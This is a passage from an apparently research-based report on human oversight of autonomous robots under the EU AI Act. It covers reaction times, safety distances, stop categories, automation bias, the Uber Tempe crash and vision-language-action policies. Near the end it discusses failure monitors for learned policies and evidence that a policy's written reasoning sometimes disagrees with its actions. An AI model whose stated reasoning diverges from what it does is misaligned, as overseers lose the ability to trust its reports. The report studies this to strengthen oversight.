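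When Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study, drivers took over about 0.6 seconds faster with a takeover request than without one. In the pooled driving data, average takeover times were longer with a request (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds), but the studies without requests more often involved partial automation, where drivers had to watch the road anyway.

The problem is worse than that comparison suggests for someone watching several robots. The overseer in the earlier example handles calls from five robots and has six seconds a minute left for each video feed. If those six seconds come all at once, nine out of ten hazards begin while she is looking elsewhere, and she takes 27 seconds on average to look back, during which a robot moving at 1.5 m/s drives 40 metres.

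Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected data on 16,446 takeovers in real traffic by 364 drivers of cars with assisted steering and speed control, and analysed 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane. Many takeovers happened without a request from the car, so the researchers timed drivers' responses from the moment the system switched off. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had started to act before the system switched off.

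Taking over did not immediately make the situation safe. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off, and in 78.5% of these the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the minimum came on average about 1.2 seconds after switch-off. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because the gap keeps closing until the brakes have had time to work, but timing should still not stop at the first touch of the pedal. The data also include only drivers who took over, so they can't be used to estimate how many hazards drivers missed.

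An alert is useful only if it leaves the driver enough time to respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars that issued a takeover request only about half a second before they left the lane. Few people could respond in that time. Even if the driver brakes, that may not be enough. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing more to avoid a collision. It also cites other researchers who would rather have the car stop automatically than request the driver's help.

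Two recent robot experiments had no alerts. In one, *Mirror Eyes* (Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2025), 33 people asked a robot to put an object on a plate and said "stop" if it made a mistake. When it reached for the wrong object, the fastest person stopped it less than 3 seconds after the action began and the slowest after almost 13. These aren't reaction times, because they include the time before the mistake was visible. But the robot moved on the same schedule for everyone, so the spread of about ten seconds came from the people.

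In one version of the experiment, the robot's eyes displayed an image of the object it was about to use. Most participants seemed to notice early when the image showed the wrong object, but they held back until the arm moved and confirmed the mistake. On average, people still stopped the robot somewhat earlier with these displays.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka et al., 2026) found a similar hesitation among more experienced users. Its 27 participants watched a simulated robot explore tunnels and could help it once per tunnel when it got into difficulty. Novices stepped in earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. Only five participants were experienced, and the statistical analysis appears to treat each person's four trials as independent, which makes the difference look more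 certain than it is. The task also involved no danger to anyone, so waiting was often reasonable. An overseer who gets used to waiting when a robot meets a blocked aisle might also wait when its arm is moving towards a picker.

None of these studies measured intervention time from beginning to end:

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Takeover request or critical event | Driver brakes, steers or presses a button |
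| Eriksson and Stanton | Takeover request | Driver resumes control |
| Krüger and colleagues | Robot begins its action | Person says "stop" |
| Helander and colleagues, pilot | Arm passes its target | Person hits the button |
| Needed for the timing condition | First perceptible sign of the hazard | Robot reaches a safe state |

### How far the driving results apply to robots

The effects probably have the same direction for people overseeing robots. An overseer holding a phone will react more slowly, an audible alarm will get her attention sooner than a flashing icon, and a few of her reactions will be far slower than the rest.

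The numbers are less transferable. Nearly all the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used simulators, and results differ even in real cars. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers recorded, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the pooled studies.

Pressing stop takes less skill than steering around an obstacle, but in other respects a robot's overseer has a harder job than a driver. She sees the scene through cameras and with a delay, and an unfamiliar arm movement is usually harder to recognise as dangerous than an imminent collision with the car in front. She may also have been watching for hours, whereas participants in a short experiment expect something to happen. A manufacturer who cited the driving average to justify a 2-second reaction time would be relying on people who mostly received an alert, waited only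 briefly and saw the road directly.

### The safety-distance formula

Machine builders already have a formula that connects time with distance, though for automatic safeguards instead of overseers. The standard ISO 13855 uses it to decide how far from a machine to place a light curtain, scanner or similar device. The aim, according to Industrial Technology's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, is for dangerous movement to have stopped before any part of the body can reach the danger point. The familiar form is:

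S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the detection zone and the hazard. K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the total time the safeguard and the machine need to stop the movement, and C is an extra distance that allows for how far someone can reach before the device detects them. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the 2024 edition's formula as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z, which roughly splits C into reach (DDS) and other allowances (Z). S must be at least 100 millimetres.

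Suppose a scanner guarding a fixed robot arm takes 0.1 seconds to detect a person, and the arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop. With a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and 0.85 metres added for reach, the required distance is 1.6 × 0.5 + 0.85 = 1.65 metres. If a remote overseer with the delays from the braking example replaced the scanner, the total time T would be 2.9 seconds and the required distance about 5.5 metres.

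The distance needed grows further if the person is also moving. During the 3.5 seconds the warehouse robot takes to halt, it travels 4.5 metres and a picker walking towards it covers 5.6 metres. They would have to be more than 10 metres apart at the first sign of danger, although 5 metres was enough when the picker stood still.

ISO 13855 isn't meant for overseers, and one reason is T, the time the system takes to respond and stop. A manufacturer can measure how quickly a scanner and a set of brakes work. Epson's manual, for instance, gives a robot's stopping time and distance at different speeds, payloads and arm extensions in *Appendix B*. No manufacturer can give a comparable figure for the person at the console, because that person might take one second to respond in the morning and ten in the afternoon.

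Automatic safeguards can also work when there is too little time for a remote person to intervene. In *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), a person takes about 0.47 seconds to cross the 75-centimetre zone in which the robot has to slow down. The vision system reacted fast enough, even with two people in view. But K is an assumption too. ISO (2010) based its values for K on walking and arm movements and did not consider people who run, jump or fall, so even a correctly placed scanner may not protect a picker who trips.

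### Disregarding, overriding, reversing and stopping

Article 14(4) distinguishes several ways to intervene. For the warehouse robot, they differ as follows:

- Disregard: the overseer ignores a route that the robot suggests. This works only if the robot waits for her.
- Override: she replaces the robot's choice with her own, for example by entering another route or taking the joystick.
- Reverse: she undoes what the robot did, for example by having it put a crate back.
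- Stop: she interrupts the movement without deciding what should happen next.

A stop is usually the fastest of these in an emergency because she doesn't have to work out an alternative first. What the robot does after she presses the button depends on the type of stop. The electrical safety standard for machinery, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories:

| Stop category | Power to the motors | Effect on the robot's arm |
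|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | Mechanical brakes grip the joints, and the arm may leave its planned path |
| 1 | Stays on until the arm has stopped, then cut | The motors slow the arm under control before the brakes lock it |
| 2 | Stays on | The motors bring the arm to rest and hold it there |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 suits a pause, after which the robot can carry on quickly.

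The European Union's Machinery Regulation contains the same basic ideas without the numbers. A normal stop ends with the power off, while an "operational stop" may leave it on if the control system keeps checking that the machine is still. An emergency stop must work as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and it must back up other safeguards rather than replace them. These rules don't apply to a machine's driving function, which has separate requirements for slowing down and braking.

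The Regulation allows a remote supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to "a safe position and a safe state", and only when she can see its movement and working area, directly or by camera. The machine must alert her to dangerous situations and perform its safety functions by itself, even while she is giving it orders. The legislators evidently did not want a picker's safety to depend on how quickly someone in a control room reacts.

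The warehouse overseer's joystick doesn't fit easily into this list, because she also uses it for ordinary work. The manufacturer would probably have to treat it as remote control, which has its own rules. One of them requires the machine to stop automatically if it receives no validation signal "within a specified time", but the Regulation leaves it to others to specify that time.

### When a halt is not a safe state

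The stop function in Article 14(4) has to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, and whether a state is safe depends on both the robot and its surroundings. Halting is usually enough for a wheeled robot on a level floor, but for some other robots it can create a new hazard or leave the old one in place.

A two-legged robot needs power to balance, so a category 0 stop can make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. A category 2 stop keeps it upright, but only as long as the balancing software works, and a fault in that software may be the reason for stopping. The robot could instead kneel or sit down before cutting the power, as a form of category 1 stop, but the time this takes counts towards the intervention time. The Machinery Regulation requires that machines be stable and that a power failure not lead to a hazardous situation, but it has no special rule for robots that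 balance. In 2025, an ISO working group was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability.

Stopping an arm that is holding a crate above a picker's head does not remove the hazard. The Regulation forbids a machine to drop what it is holding, even when the power or network fails, so a gripper that opens without electricity would not comply. If the gripper holds and the brakes lock, the crate is still hanging over the picker. Krüger and colleagues programmed their robot to put down whatever it was holding and then stop. That works well at a table, but here it could lower the crate onto the picker. A safer procedure is for the robot to hold still until the picker has moved away, so the hazard lasts until someone tells him to move and he does.

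A surgical robot may be gripping tissue when the surgeon stops it. If the instrument opens, it may release a bleeding vessel, and if it pulls back, it may tear something. Holding still is often the least bad option, but the patient continues to breathe and may continue to bleed. The safe state therefore has to include a way for the surgical team to free the instrument by hand and continue without the robot. An assessor applying Article 14 to such a robot would need more than a demonstration that the stop button freezes the arm. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, does not cover medical robots. Surgical robots have a separate standard, IEC 80601-2-77.

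A driverless vehicle that stops in a live lane may avoid an obstacle ahead but be hit from behind by a lorry. Stopping on the shoulder is safer, but the vehicle has to keep driving to get there. Road vehicles mostly fall outside the Machinery Regulation, but UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, generally requires the car to wait at least ten seconds for the driver to respond to a takeover request before it begins a manoeuvre to minimise the risk. Article 14 sets no comparable figure, and the ten-second wait does not guarantee that every driver will respond.

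If a warehouse robot halts where forklifts cross, its intervention time ends only when it has left the crossing or somebody has stopped the forklifts. An overseer who presses stop after 2 seconds might need another 20 seconds to move the robot aside, and a test that measured only the time until the wheels stopped would miss most of the intervention time.

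## How passive monitoring affects human performance

A warehouse overseer may watch a robot for weeks before she has to stop it. People who take over from automation they were only monitoring tend to respond more slowly or less well than people who were controlling the machine all along. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes four problems that can arise once a person leaves the control loop. The warehouse examples are not from the paper.

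| Problem | What changes | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Declining vigilance | Attention fades during a long watch in which little happens | After an hour of empty aisles, the overseer misses a picker who is plainly visible on her screen |
| Complacency | The person trusts the automation too much and checks it less | The robot has never mishandled a crate, so she stops looking at the arm's camera feed |
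| Lost situation awareness | The person no longer knows what the machine is doing or what it will do next | She sees the arm swing but doesn't know which crate it is reaching for |
| Lost skill | Manual control gets worse without practice | She takes the joystick and knocks a crate off the shelf |

An operator who has become complacent or less vigilant notices a hazard later, and one who has lost situation awareness takes longer to understand it. Lost skill matters less if the robot is safe once it halts, because pressing a button takes little practice, but more if the operator then has to steer the robot off a forklift crossing.

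The problems can also build on one another. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine, so the pilot didn't know anything was wrong until the autopilot failed. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

An overseer's attention can drift even if they don't trust the machine too much. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews research connecting monitoring failures with mind wandering, in which people think about something unrelated to the task. This can happen while the overseer is looking at the screen.

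### Complacency and automation bias

Article 14(4)(b) names only automation bias, which leads to errors of omission and commission. A person makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and an error of commission when she follows its wrong advice. For example, an overseer makes an error of commission if she approves the robot software's proposed route through aisle 7 when a picker has just radioed that he is on a ladder there.

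Complacency concerns how closely an overseer checks the machine. An overseer who ignores a robot arm's camera feed is complacent even if the robot has given no advice and nothing has gone wrong yet. Complacency overlaps with automation bias, since an overseer who misses a hazard may have stopped checking because she assumed the software would warn her. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) describes them as different results of overlapping processes in which attention plays a central part.

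They also conclude that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

A robot that is already moving rarely gives its overseer a recommendation to accept or reject, so the overseer is more likely to fail by not watching than by accepting a bad recommendation. Article 14 partly addresses this, because paragraph 4(a) requires that overseers be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies. But a manufacturer that worked through the list in paragraph 4 and trained overseers only on automation bias would not prepare them for the more likely failure.

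### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can make the human part of a job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. In the chemical plants and aircraft she had in mind, this usually meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that laboratory studies of vigilance showed that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to detect rare abnormalities, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

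If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The warehouse overseer faces this problem with a policy that issues tens of movement commands a second.

Taking over from automation is also hard, because skills fade without use. An operator usually has to intervene when something unusual is happening, which takes more skill than normal operation does. She also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her time depended on people who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. A warehouse overseer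 whose first job with robots is watching one has no earlier skill to rely on.

Bainbridge argued from examples and did not test her argument in an experiment. Her points about taking over apply most strongly to a plant or aircraft that nobody can simply switch off. Where stopping is easy and cheap, she recommended automatic shutdown. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If such a response was impossible and the cost of failure was unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. On that reasoning, the warehouse robot's scanner should protect the picker, and the overseer should deal with slower problems.

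### Experiments on detecting and handling failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulation in four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the system detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

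After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation stayed constant were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation kept changing. Because the study compared constant automation with changing automation, rather than good with bad, consistent behaviour may be enough to make a robot's overseer complacent, even if the robot's performance is not excellent.

When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation was steady. This is encouraging for an overseer who only watches, but the overseer of five robots in the earlier example spends half her time answering calls for help, so her situation is much closer to that of the people who missed failures. The result is consistent with Bainbridge's view that people can keep watching for only about half an hour, because each session lasted just 30 minutes.

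Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied what people do once they know that automation has failed. Participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to reach decisions. When it failed, those who had lost awareness of the situation took longer to decide for themselves. Participants who had kept more control lost less awareness, and Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from active to passive processing. Reported workload didn't differ significantly between levels of automation, so overload is an unlikely explanation.

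A small, more recent study supports the link with passivity. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. Four flight values drifted slightly throughout. Occasionally one changed significantly for three seconds, and the participant had to judge whether the autopilot had followed a rule. The wait between these changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds, and short waits were the most common.

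People responded more slowly after longer waits. The researchers chose the mix of waits so that participants couldn't work out that a change was due, which makes loss of engagement a more convincing explanation. But they excluded trials without a response, roughly one in ten, from the analysis of reaction times, so it covers only delays. In a warehouse, a missed hazard has very different consequences from a delayed stop. The longest wait was also just over a minute and a half, while an overseer might wait for days.

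Research on driving is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies found unsuitable mental workload under partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Partial automation still requires drivers to watch the road, so it doesn't make them all equally passive.

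Direct evidence about robots is scarcer. The experiments by Krüger and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, described earlier, found that people hesitated to interrupt a robot, but neither tested the effect of hours with nothing to do. Li, Wickens and colleagues simulated the control of a robotic arm in routine and abnormal situations. In what appears to be an early version of their results, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload but lowered people's awareness of the situation. Endsley and Kiris would predict this pattern, though controlling a simulated arm differs from watching five robots through a shift.

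### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Onnasch and colleagues tested this pattern in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much they automated and by how well people performed, treating conditions as tied if the difference was not statistically significant. A correlation of +1 between the two rankings means that performance always improved with more automation, −1 that it always got worse, and 0 that there was no consistent trend.

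| Experiments | Routine performance | Performance after the automation broke down |
|---|---|---|
| All with relevant data | +0.51 | −0.34 |
| Those comparing help with information and help with choosing actions | +0.68 | −0.90 |

Automation therefore tended to improve people's performance while it worked and worsen it when it failed. The harm appeared greatest once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. The paper suggests that choosing actions helps people stay aware of the situation, and it recommends keeping them involved in choosing and carrying out actions if their performance after a failure is a serious concern. The warehouse robot is well past this boundary because its policy chooses and carries out every arm movement.

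The −0.90 is weak evidence. Six experiments crossed the boundary, but only two measured performance after a complete breakdown. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The figure for all the experiments rests on nine studies, of which five showed a negative trend, three practically none and one a positive trend. Rank correlations also don't measure the size of an effect, so an assessor can't convert −0.34 into extra seconds of intervention time.

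Kaber and Endsley describe an experiment in which 30 students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. The students worked at ten levels of automation, and in some trials the computer handed full control back to them three times, for a minute each. While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes when the computer only helped carry out their decisions, and fewer when they and the computer devised the strategy together. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which uses the same scale, found that people recovered less well after a failure when they had no part in carrying out the task. The correlation between the overall level of automation and recovery was close to zero, which hid this effect. Situation awareness tended to rise with automation.

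Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results apply to professional work. In their simulator experiment with licensed nuclear operators, awareness improved as the automation of procedures increased, whereas the trade-off predicts that it should worsen. The predicted gains in routine performance and workload didn't appear either.

They attribute the difference mainly to the participants and tasks. Students can learn a laboratory task in a few hours, whereas a nuclear plant behaves in ways that a simple model may not predict. They also agree with Kaber that performance with automation probably depends on factors beyond how one person processes information, such as teamwork and trust.

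Their results are strong evidence against assuming that professionals always lose awareness as automation increases. They are much weaker evidence about emergencies, because they include no score for performance after the automation failed. Only one of the five experiments with non-student participants that Jamieson and Skraaning compare has such a score. That experiment tested air traffic controllers, and the score showed no significant trend. The dispute about how professionals recover from failures therefore depends on very little data.

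Onnasch and colleagues found that expertise didn't change the trade-off, but their sample included so few professionals that they could easily have missed an effect. They cited a study of airline pilots in which automation helped when it was right and hurt when it failed, although the study's design provided no score for a complete breakdown. They also acknowledged that treating every non-significant difference as a tie could hide real effects. This also applies to the ties scored as zero among the professionals. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off model and argues that both simpler and more elaborate versions can answer some of Kaber's doubts about its use in design.

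A complex scenario probably kept the nuclear operators busy with the plant, so they may never have been as passive as someone watching an empty warehouse aisle. The warehouse overseer is also unlikely to have a nuclear operator's training. An assessor should not rely on the nuclear results to assume that she will stay alert, but should not assume that she will perform like a student either.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

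On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat. The operator had been on the road for about 19 minutes, and the crash site was dry and lit, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash.

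Uber's system relied on an attentive operator to intervene if it failed. The operator could take control by turning the steering wheel, pressing the brake or accelerator, or pushing one of two buttons. But footage from inside the car showed her looking for an extended period towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, according to NTSB findings reported in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video.

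The car's sensors had noticed the pedestrian in time. The NTSB's findings there and in Smart Cities Dive, together with the newsletter article *Blind Spot*, give this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | Kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer around her as if she were standing still |
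| 1.2 | Recognised an imminent collision, with the car moving at 40 mph |
| 0.2 | Alerted the operator that the car was slowing down |

The car did not brake hard even 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's developers had disabled the driving system's emergency braking and steering because these functions behaved erratically, so the car only slowed gradually. Volvo had fitted its own automatic emergency braking and a function that checked the driver's alertness, but neither worked while Uber's computer was driving. The operator grabbed the wheel after the alert, far too late to prevent the crash.

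By a rough calculation, the operator would have had to see the pedestrian at least 3.3 seconds before impact to stop the car in time. This assumes that she needed 2 seconds to react and that the car could brake at 7 m/s². At 40 mph, or about 18 m/s, the car would then have travelled about 59 metres before stopping, a distance it would cover in 3.3 seconds without braking. Seeing the pedestrian when the sensors first detected her would have given the operator more than two seconds to spare. But the sensors may have detected the pedestrian before a person could have seen her, so this doesn't establish that an attentive operator would have prevented the crash.

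In Sterz and colleagues' terms for effective oversight, the operator had causal power over the car but no epistemic access to the danger. She could brake, but she didn't know she had any reason to. Complacency fits her inattention better than a simple decline in vigilance does, because the trip was short and she had chosen to look at something else. However, one crash can't show how much the automation contributed, since drivers of ordinary cars look at their phones too.

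Uber had also made each operator's attention more important by cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune, when other companies such as Cruise used two. The Uber unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, an improvement that wouldn't depend on where the operator was looking.

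### Which remedies have evidence behind them

An audible alert can reach an overseer who is looking away, but it can't come before the software has detected the danger. In Tempe, it came 0.2 seconds before impact. People may also stop checking for themselves once they have an alarm. Kaber and Endsley describe an airliner that crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew had relied on an automatic warning of incorrect wing settings and didn't check the settings themselves, and the warning failed.

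Bainbridge suggested "alarms on alarms" for events that people must notice quickly, but warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A warehouse robot that repeatedly corrects a slipping grip should therefore report these corrections, even if it hasn't dropped anything yet. An assessor could check this by disconnecting a sensor and seeing whether the console shows the fault.

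Cameras that monitor the overseer's attention are a more experimental remedy. Ficarella and colleagues found that people looked around the display less both when they were less vigilant and after long waits, while blinks, eyelid opening and other measures helped tell the two states apart. A statistical model used such measures to predict reaction times better than chance. Such a model can still produce many false alarms, and the data came from 12 people in a laboratory. A simpler device that only detects when someone has looked away for several seconds might have helped in Tempe, but it wouldn't detect an overseer who was staring at the screen and thinking about something else. If the warehouse company used the attention data to evaluate its overseer's performance, the monitoring system could itself become high-risk, like the one for evaluating pickers.

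Changing overseers every half hour would stay within the limit that Bainbridge took from the vigilance studies. But the new overseer would start without knowing what each robot has been doing, a problem suggested by her point about operators arriving early. Catching up should take less time for a few crate-carrying robots than for a chemical plant, and the two overseers could overlap for a few minutes. The thesis *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* tested a related idea by having 30 people switch between manual control and automation. The share of time under automation affected how hard people felt they were working and how well they did a second task, but it had little effect on their awareness or performance in the main task. Variety may make the job more bearable without making oversight much safer.

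A second overseer gives the company another chance to catch a hazard. However, research has found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so two people are less than twice as effective as one, particularly if they share a screen and read the same reassuring status message.

Keeping the overseer active has the most experimental support. The evidence includes Endsley and Kiris, the meta-analysis, and *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), which compared a fully automated simulated cockpit with one in which the computer found and identified a target but the pilot released the weapons. Participants responded faster to a monitoring task in the partly automated version. Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if that was impractical.

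The overseer's activity has to involve whatever might go wrong. If she chooses the robot's routes, she will probably know where it is, but she may still have no idea what its arm is doing. Moving some crates by joystick would help her keep track of the arm, but deliveries would be slower and perhaps more crates would be dropped. Giving her more to do can also make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance lowered overall performance because the operator made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well.

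Companies can also seed failures by staging hazards to keep the overseer watchful. The 1993 experiment gives this some indirect support, since people noticed more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make the computer really fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting it. A staged hazard avoids part of this problem if the overseer learns afterwards that it was a drill. The warehouse could put a dummy in the robot's path behind a barrier, or play a recorded near miss on the overseer's screen. But if drills are much more common than real hazards, she may assume that every alarming picture is a drill. A later section covers whether such tests can also show compliance.

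### Awareness of a bias is not protection from it

A manufacturer could respond to Article 14(4)(b) by adding a page on automation bias to the manual and a slide to the training course. The overseer could then explain the bias, but if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that training and instructions can't prevent it, her ability to explain it is poor evidence that she would reject the route through aisle 7.

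Training is still worthwhile because it can teach the overseer what the robot does badly and what to do when it fails. The kind of training probably matters too. Research before the 2014 meta-analysis had found that experiencing an automation failure affects how people work with the automation, but none of the experiments in the meta-analysis included such a failure in training. An overseer is likely to learn more from practising with a robot that proposes a bad route than from being warned that it might.

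On its own, Article 14(4)(b) requires only that the overseer can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the software. But paragraph 1 requires effective oversight, and under paragraph 3 the provider must identify the measures for achieving it. A provider that knows awareness isn't enough should therefore change the task as well as describe the bias. The console could have the overseer choose a route before it shows the software's recommendation, or open the camera view of an aisle before approving a route through it. Neither would prevent every mistake, and the warehouse company would have to check that she didn't start clicking through the extra step without looking.

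The instructions for use should also state the conditions under which the manufacturer expects the overseer to stay attentive: how long she watches at a stretch, how many robots she oversees, what other work she does, and how often she has to act. The warehouse company can then organise shifts to match, and an assessor can compare the plan with what people in the control room do. If the manufacturer can't support its assumptions about attention, it should calculate what the robot would hit if nobody pressed the stop button.

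## Overseeing robots that run learned policies

Most of the research described so far concerns machines that follow rules written by engineers, such as autopilots and chemical plants. In principle, operators could learn from a manual what these machines would do, but a learned policy has no written rules that a manual could list.

### From camera images to motor commands

Many current robots run a vision-language-action model (VLA), a learned policy that takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the blue crate on the trolley". *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a general-purpose VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes VLAs with up to 552 billion parameters.

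ScaleVLA has two parts. The backbone turns the images and the instruction into a long list of numbers called features. The action head combines these features with the robot's current state, such as its joint angles, and produces a short sequence of motor commands called a chunk.

To train the action head, an algorithm takes a chunk from a human demonstration and mixes it with random noise:

mixed chunk = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × demonstration

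The value τ varies between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (the demonstration). The head learns to use the mixed chunk to predict the difference between the demonstration and the noise. When the robot is running, there is no demonstration, so the head starts from fresh noise and corrects it in four steps. Suppose one number in the chunk is how far the gripper moves forwards in centimetres, and the right value is 1.0. If the noise is −0.6, a perfect head predicts a difference of 1.6 and adds a quarter of it at each step, which gives −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. Since each chunk starts from different noise, the robot may move differently in two identical scenes.

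In one of ScaleVLA's set-ups, a chunk has 16 commands, and the robot carries out eight of them before the model computes a new chunk from new images. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives timings for another VLA in simulation. The simulated robot also carries out eight commands at a time, which takes 0.4 seconds at 20 commands a second, and the model needs about 0.05 seconds to compute a chunk.

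If a picker reaches towards the crate just after the camera has taken its image, such a policy can't respond to him until the next chunk, up to 0.4 seconds later. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 20 centimetres in 0.4 seconds. The overseer's stop command must therefore bypass the policy. In another ScaleVLA set-up, the robot executes buffered commands while the model computes the next ones, so a stop that only paused the model would let the arm finish those movements. An assessor can press stop in the middle of a chunk to check that the arm doesn't complete the remaining movements.

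### What the overseer can't know in advance

The overseer can't get a complete list of the ways a learned policy fails. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, show one policy failing in six ways at the simple task of putting a square onto a peg. It dropped the square early or late, never picked it up, or left it on the peg at one of three wrong angles. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) sorts failures into two broad categories, erratic movement and lack of progress, but acknowledges that these may not cover every failure.

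The person overseeing the robot also has no plan to read. Route-planning software can show its route on a map, but a vision-language-action (VLA) model outputs numbers that specify the robot's movements for the next fraction of a second. Developers are working on this. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) presents a model with a "thinking" stage, and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks named features inside the policy. In one failed run, the features for a closing gripper became active early, but those for the gripper being near the bowl never did.

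Such records could help an engineer after an accident, but they are less useful to the overseer during one, because she can't read a sentence every 0.4 seconds. The written reasoning also has to match what the robot then does. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) cites research on checking whether the predicted results of a policy's actions agree with its written reasoning, which suggests that they sometimes don't.

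A policy can also fail while assigning high probabilities to its commands. Some VLAs choose their commands from a set of options and give each option a probability. *SAFE* (2025) tested whether four measures of uncertainty based on these probabilities could identify failed runs. On average, they ranked a failed run as more uncertain than a successful one only 48 to 62% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The same paper reports that VLAs succeed in 80 to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30 to 60% at new ones without further training. The overseer therefore can't rely on low probabilities to warn of failure when the robot meets an unfamiliar crate.

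Finally, what the overseer has learned about the robot can go out of date. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a VLA that improves by training on its own experience and on human corrections. After an update, a robot running such a model may handle wet crates better but approach shelves from a different side. A movement she learned to ignore last month may now be a sign of trouble. The next section covers the legal effect of such updates.

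### Which of the older assumptions survive

Levels of automation and supervisory control theory are easiest to apply when the division of tasks between human and machine is fixed, and the overseer can accurately predict what the machine will do and recognise an abnormal state.

A learned policy weakens the first assumption. The robot may grasp a crate reliably in aisle 3 and fail with the same crate in aisle 9, where the light is different, so the tasks it can safely do alone vary from place to place. The manufacturer can still fix the division by listing the permitted crates, aisles and jobs and leaving everything else to people, as long as somebody, or some device, notices when the robot has left the listed conditions. Older theory also allowed the division to change over time, since learning from experience is one of Sheridan's five supervisor roles.

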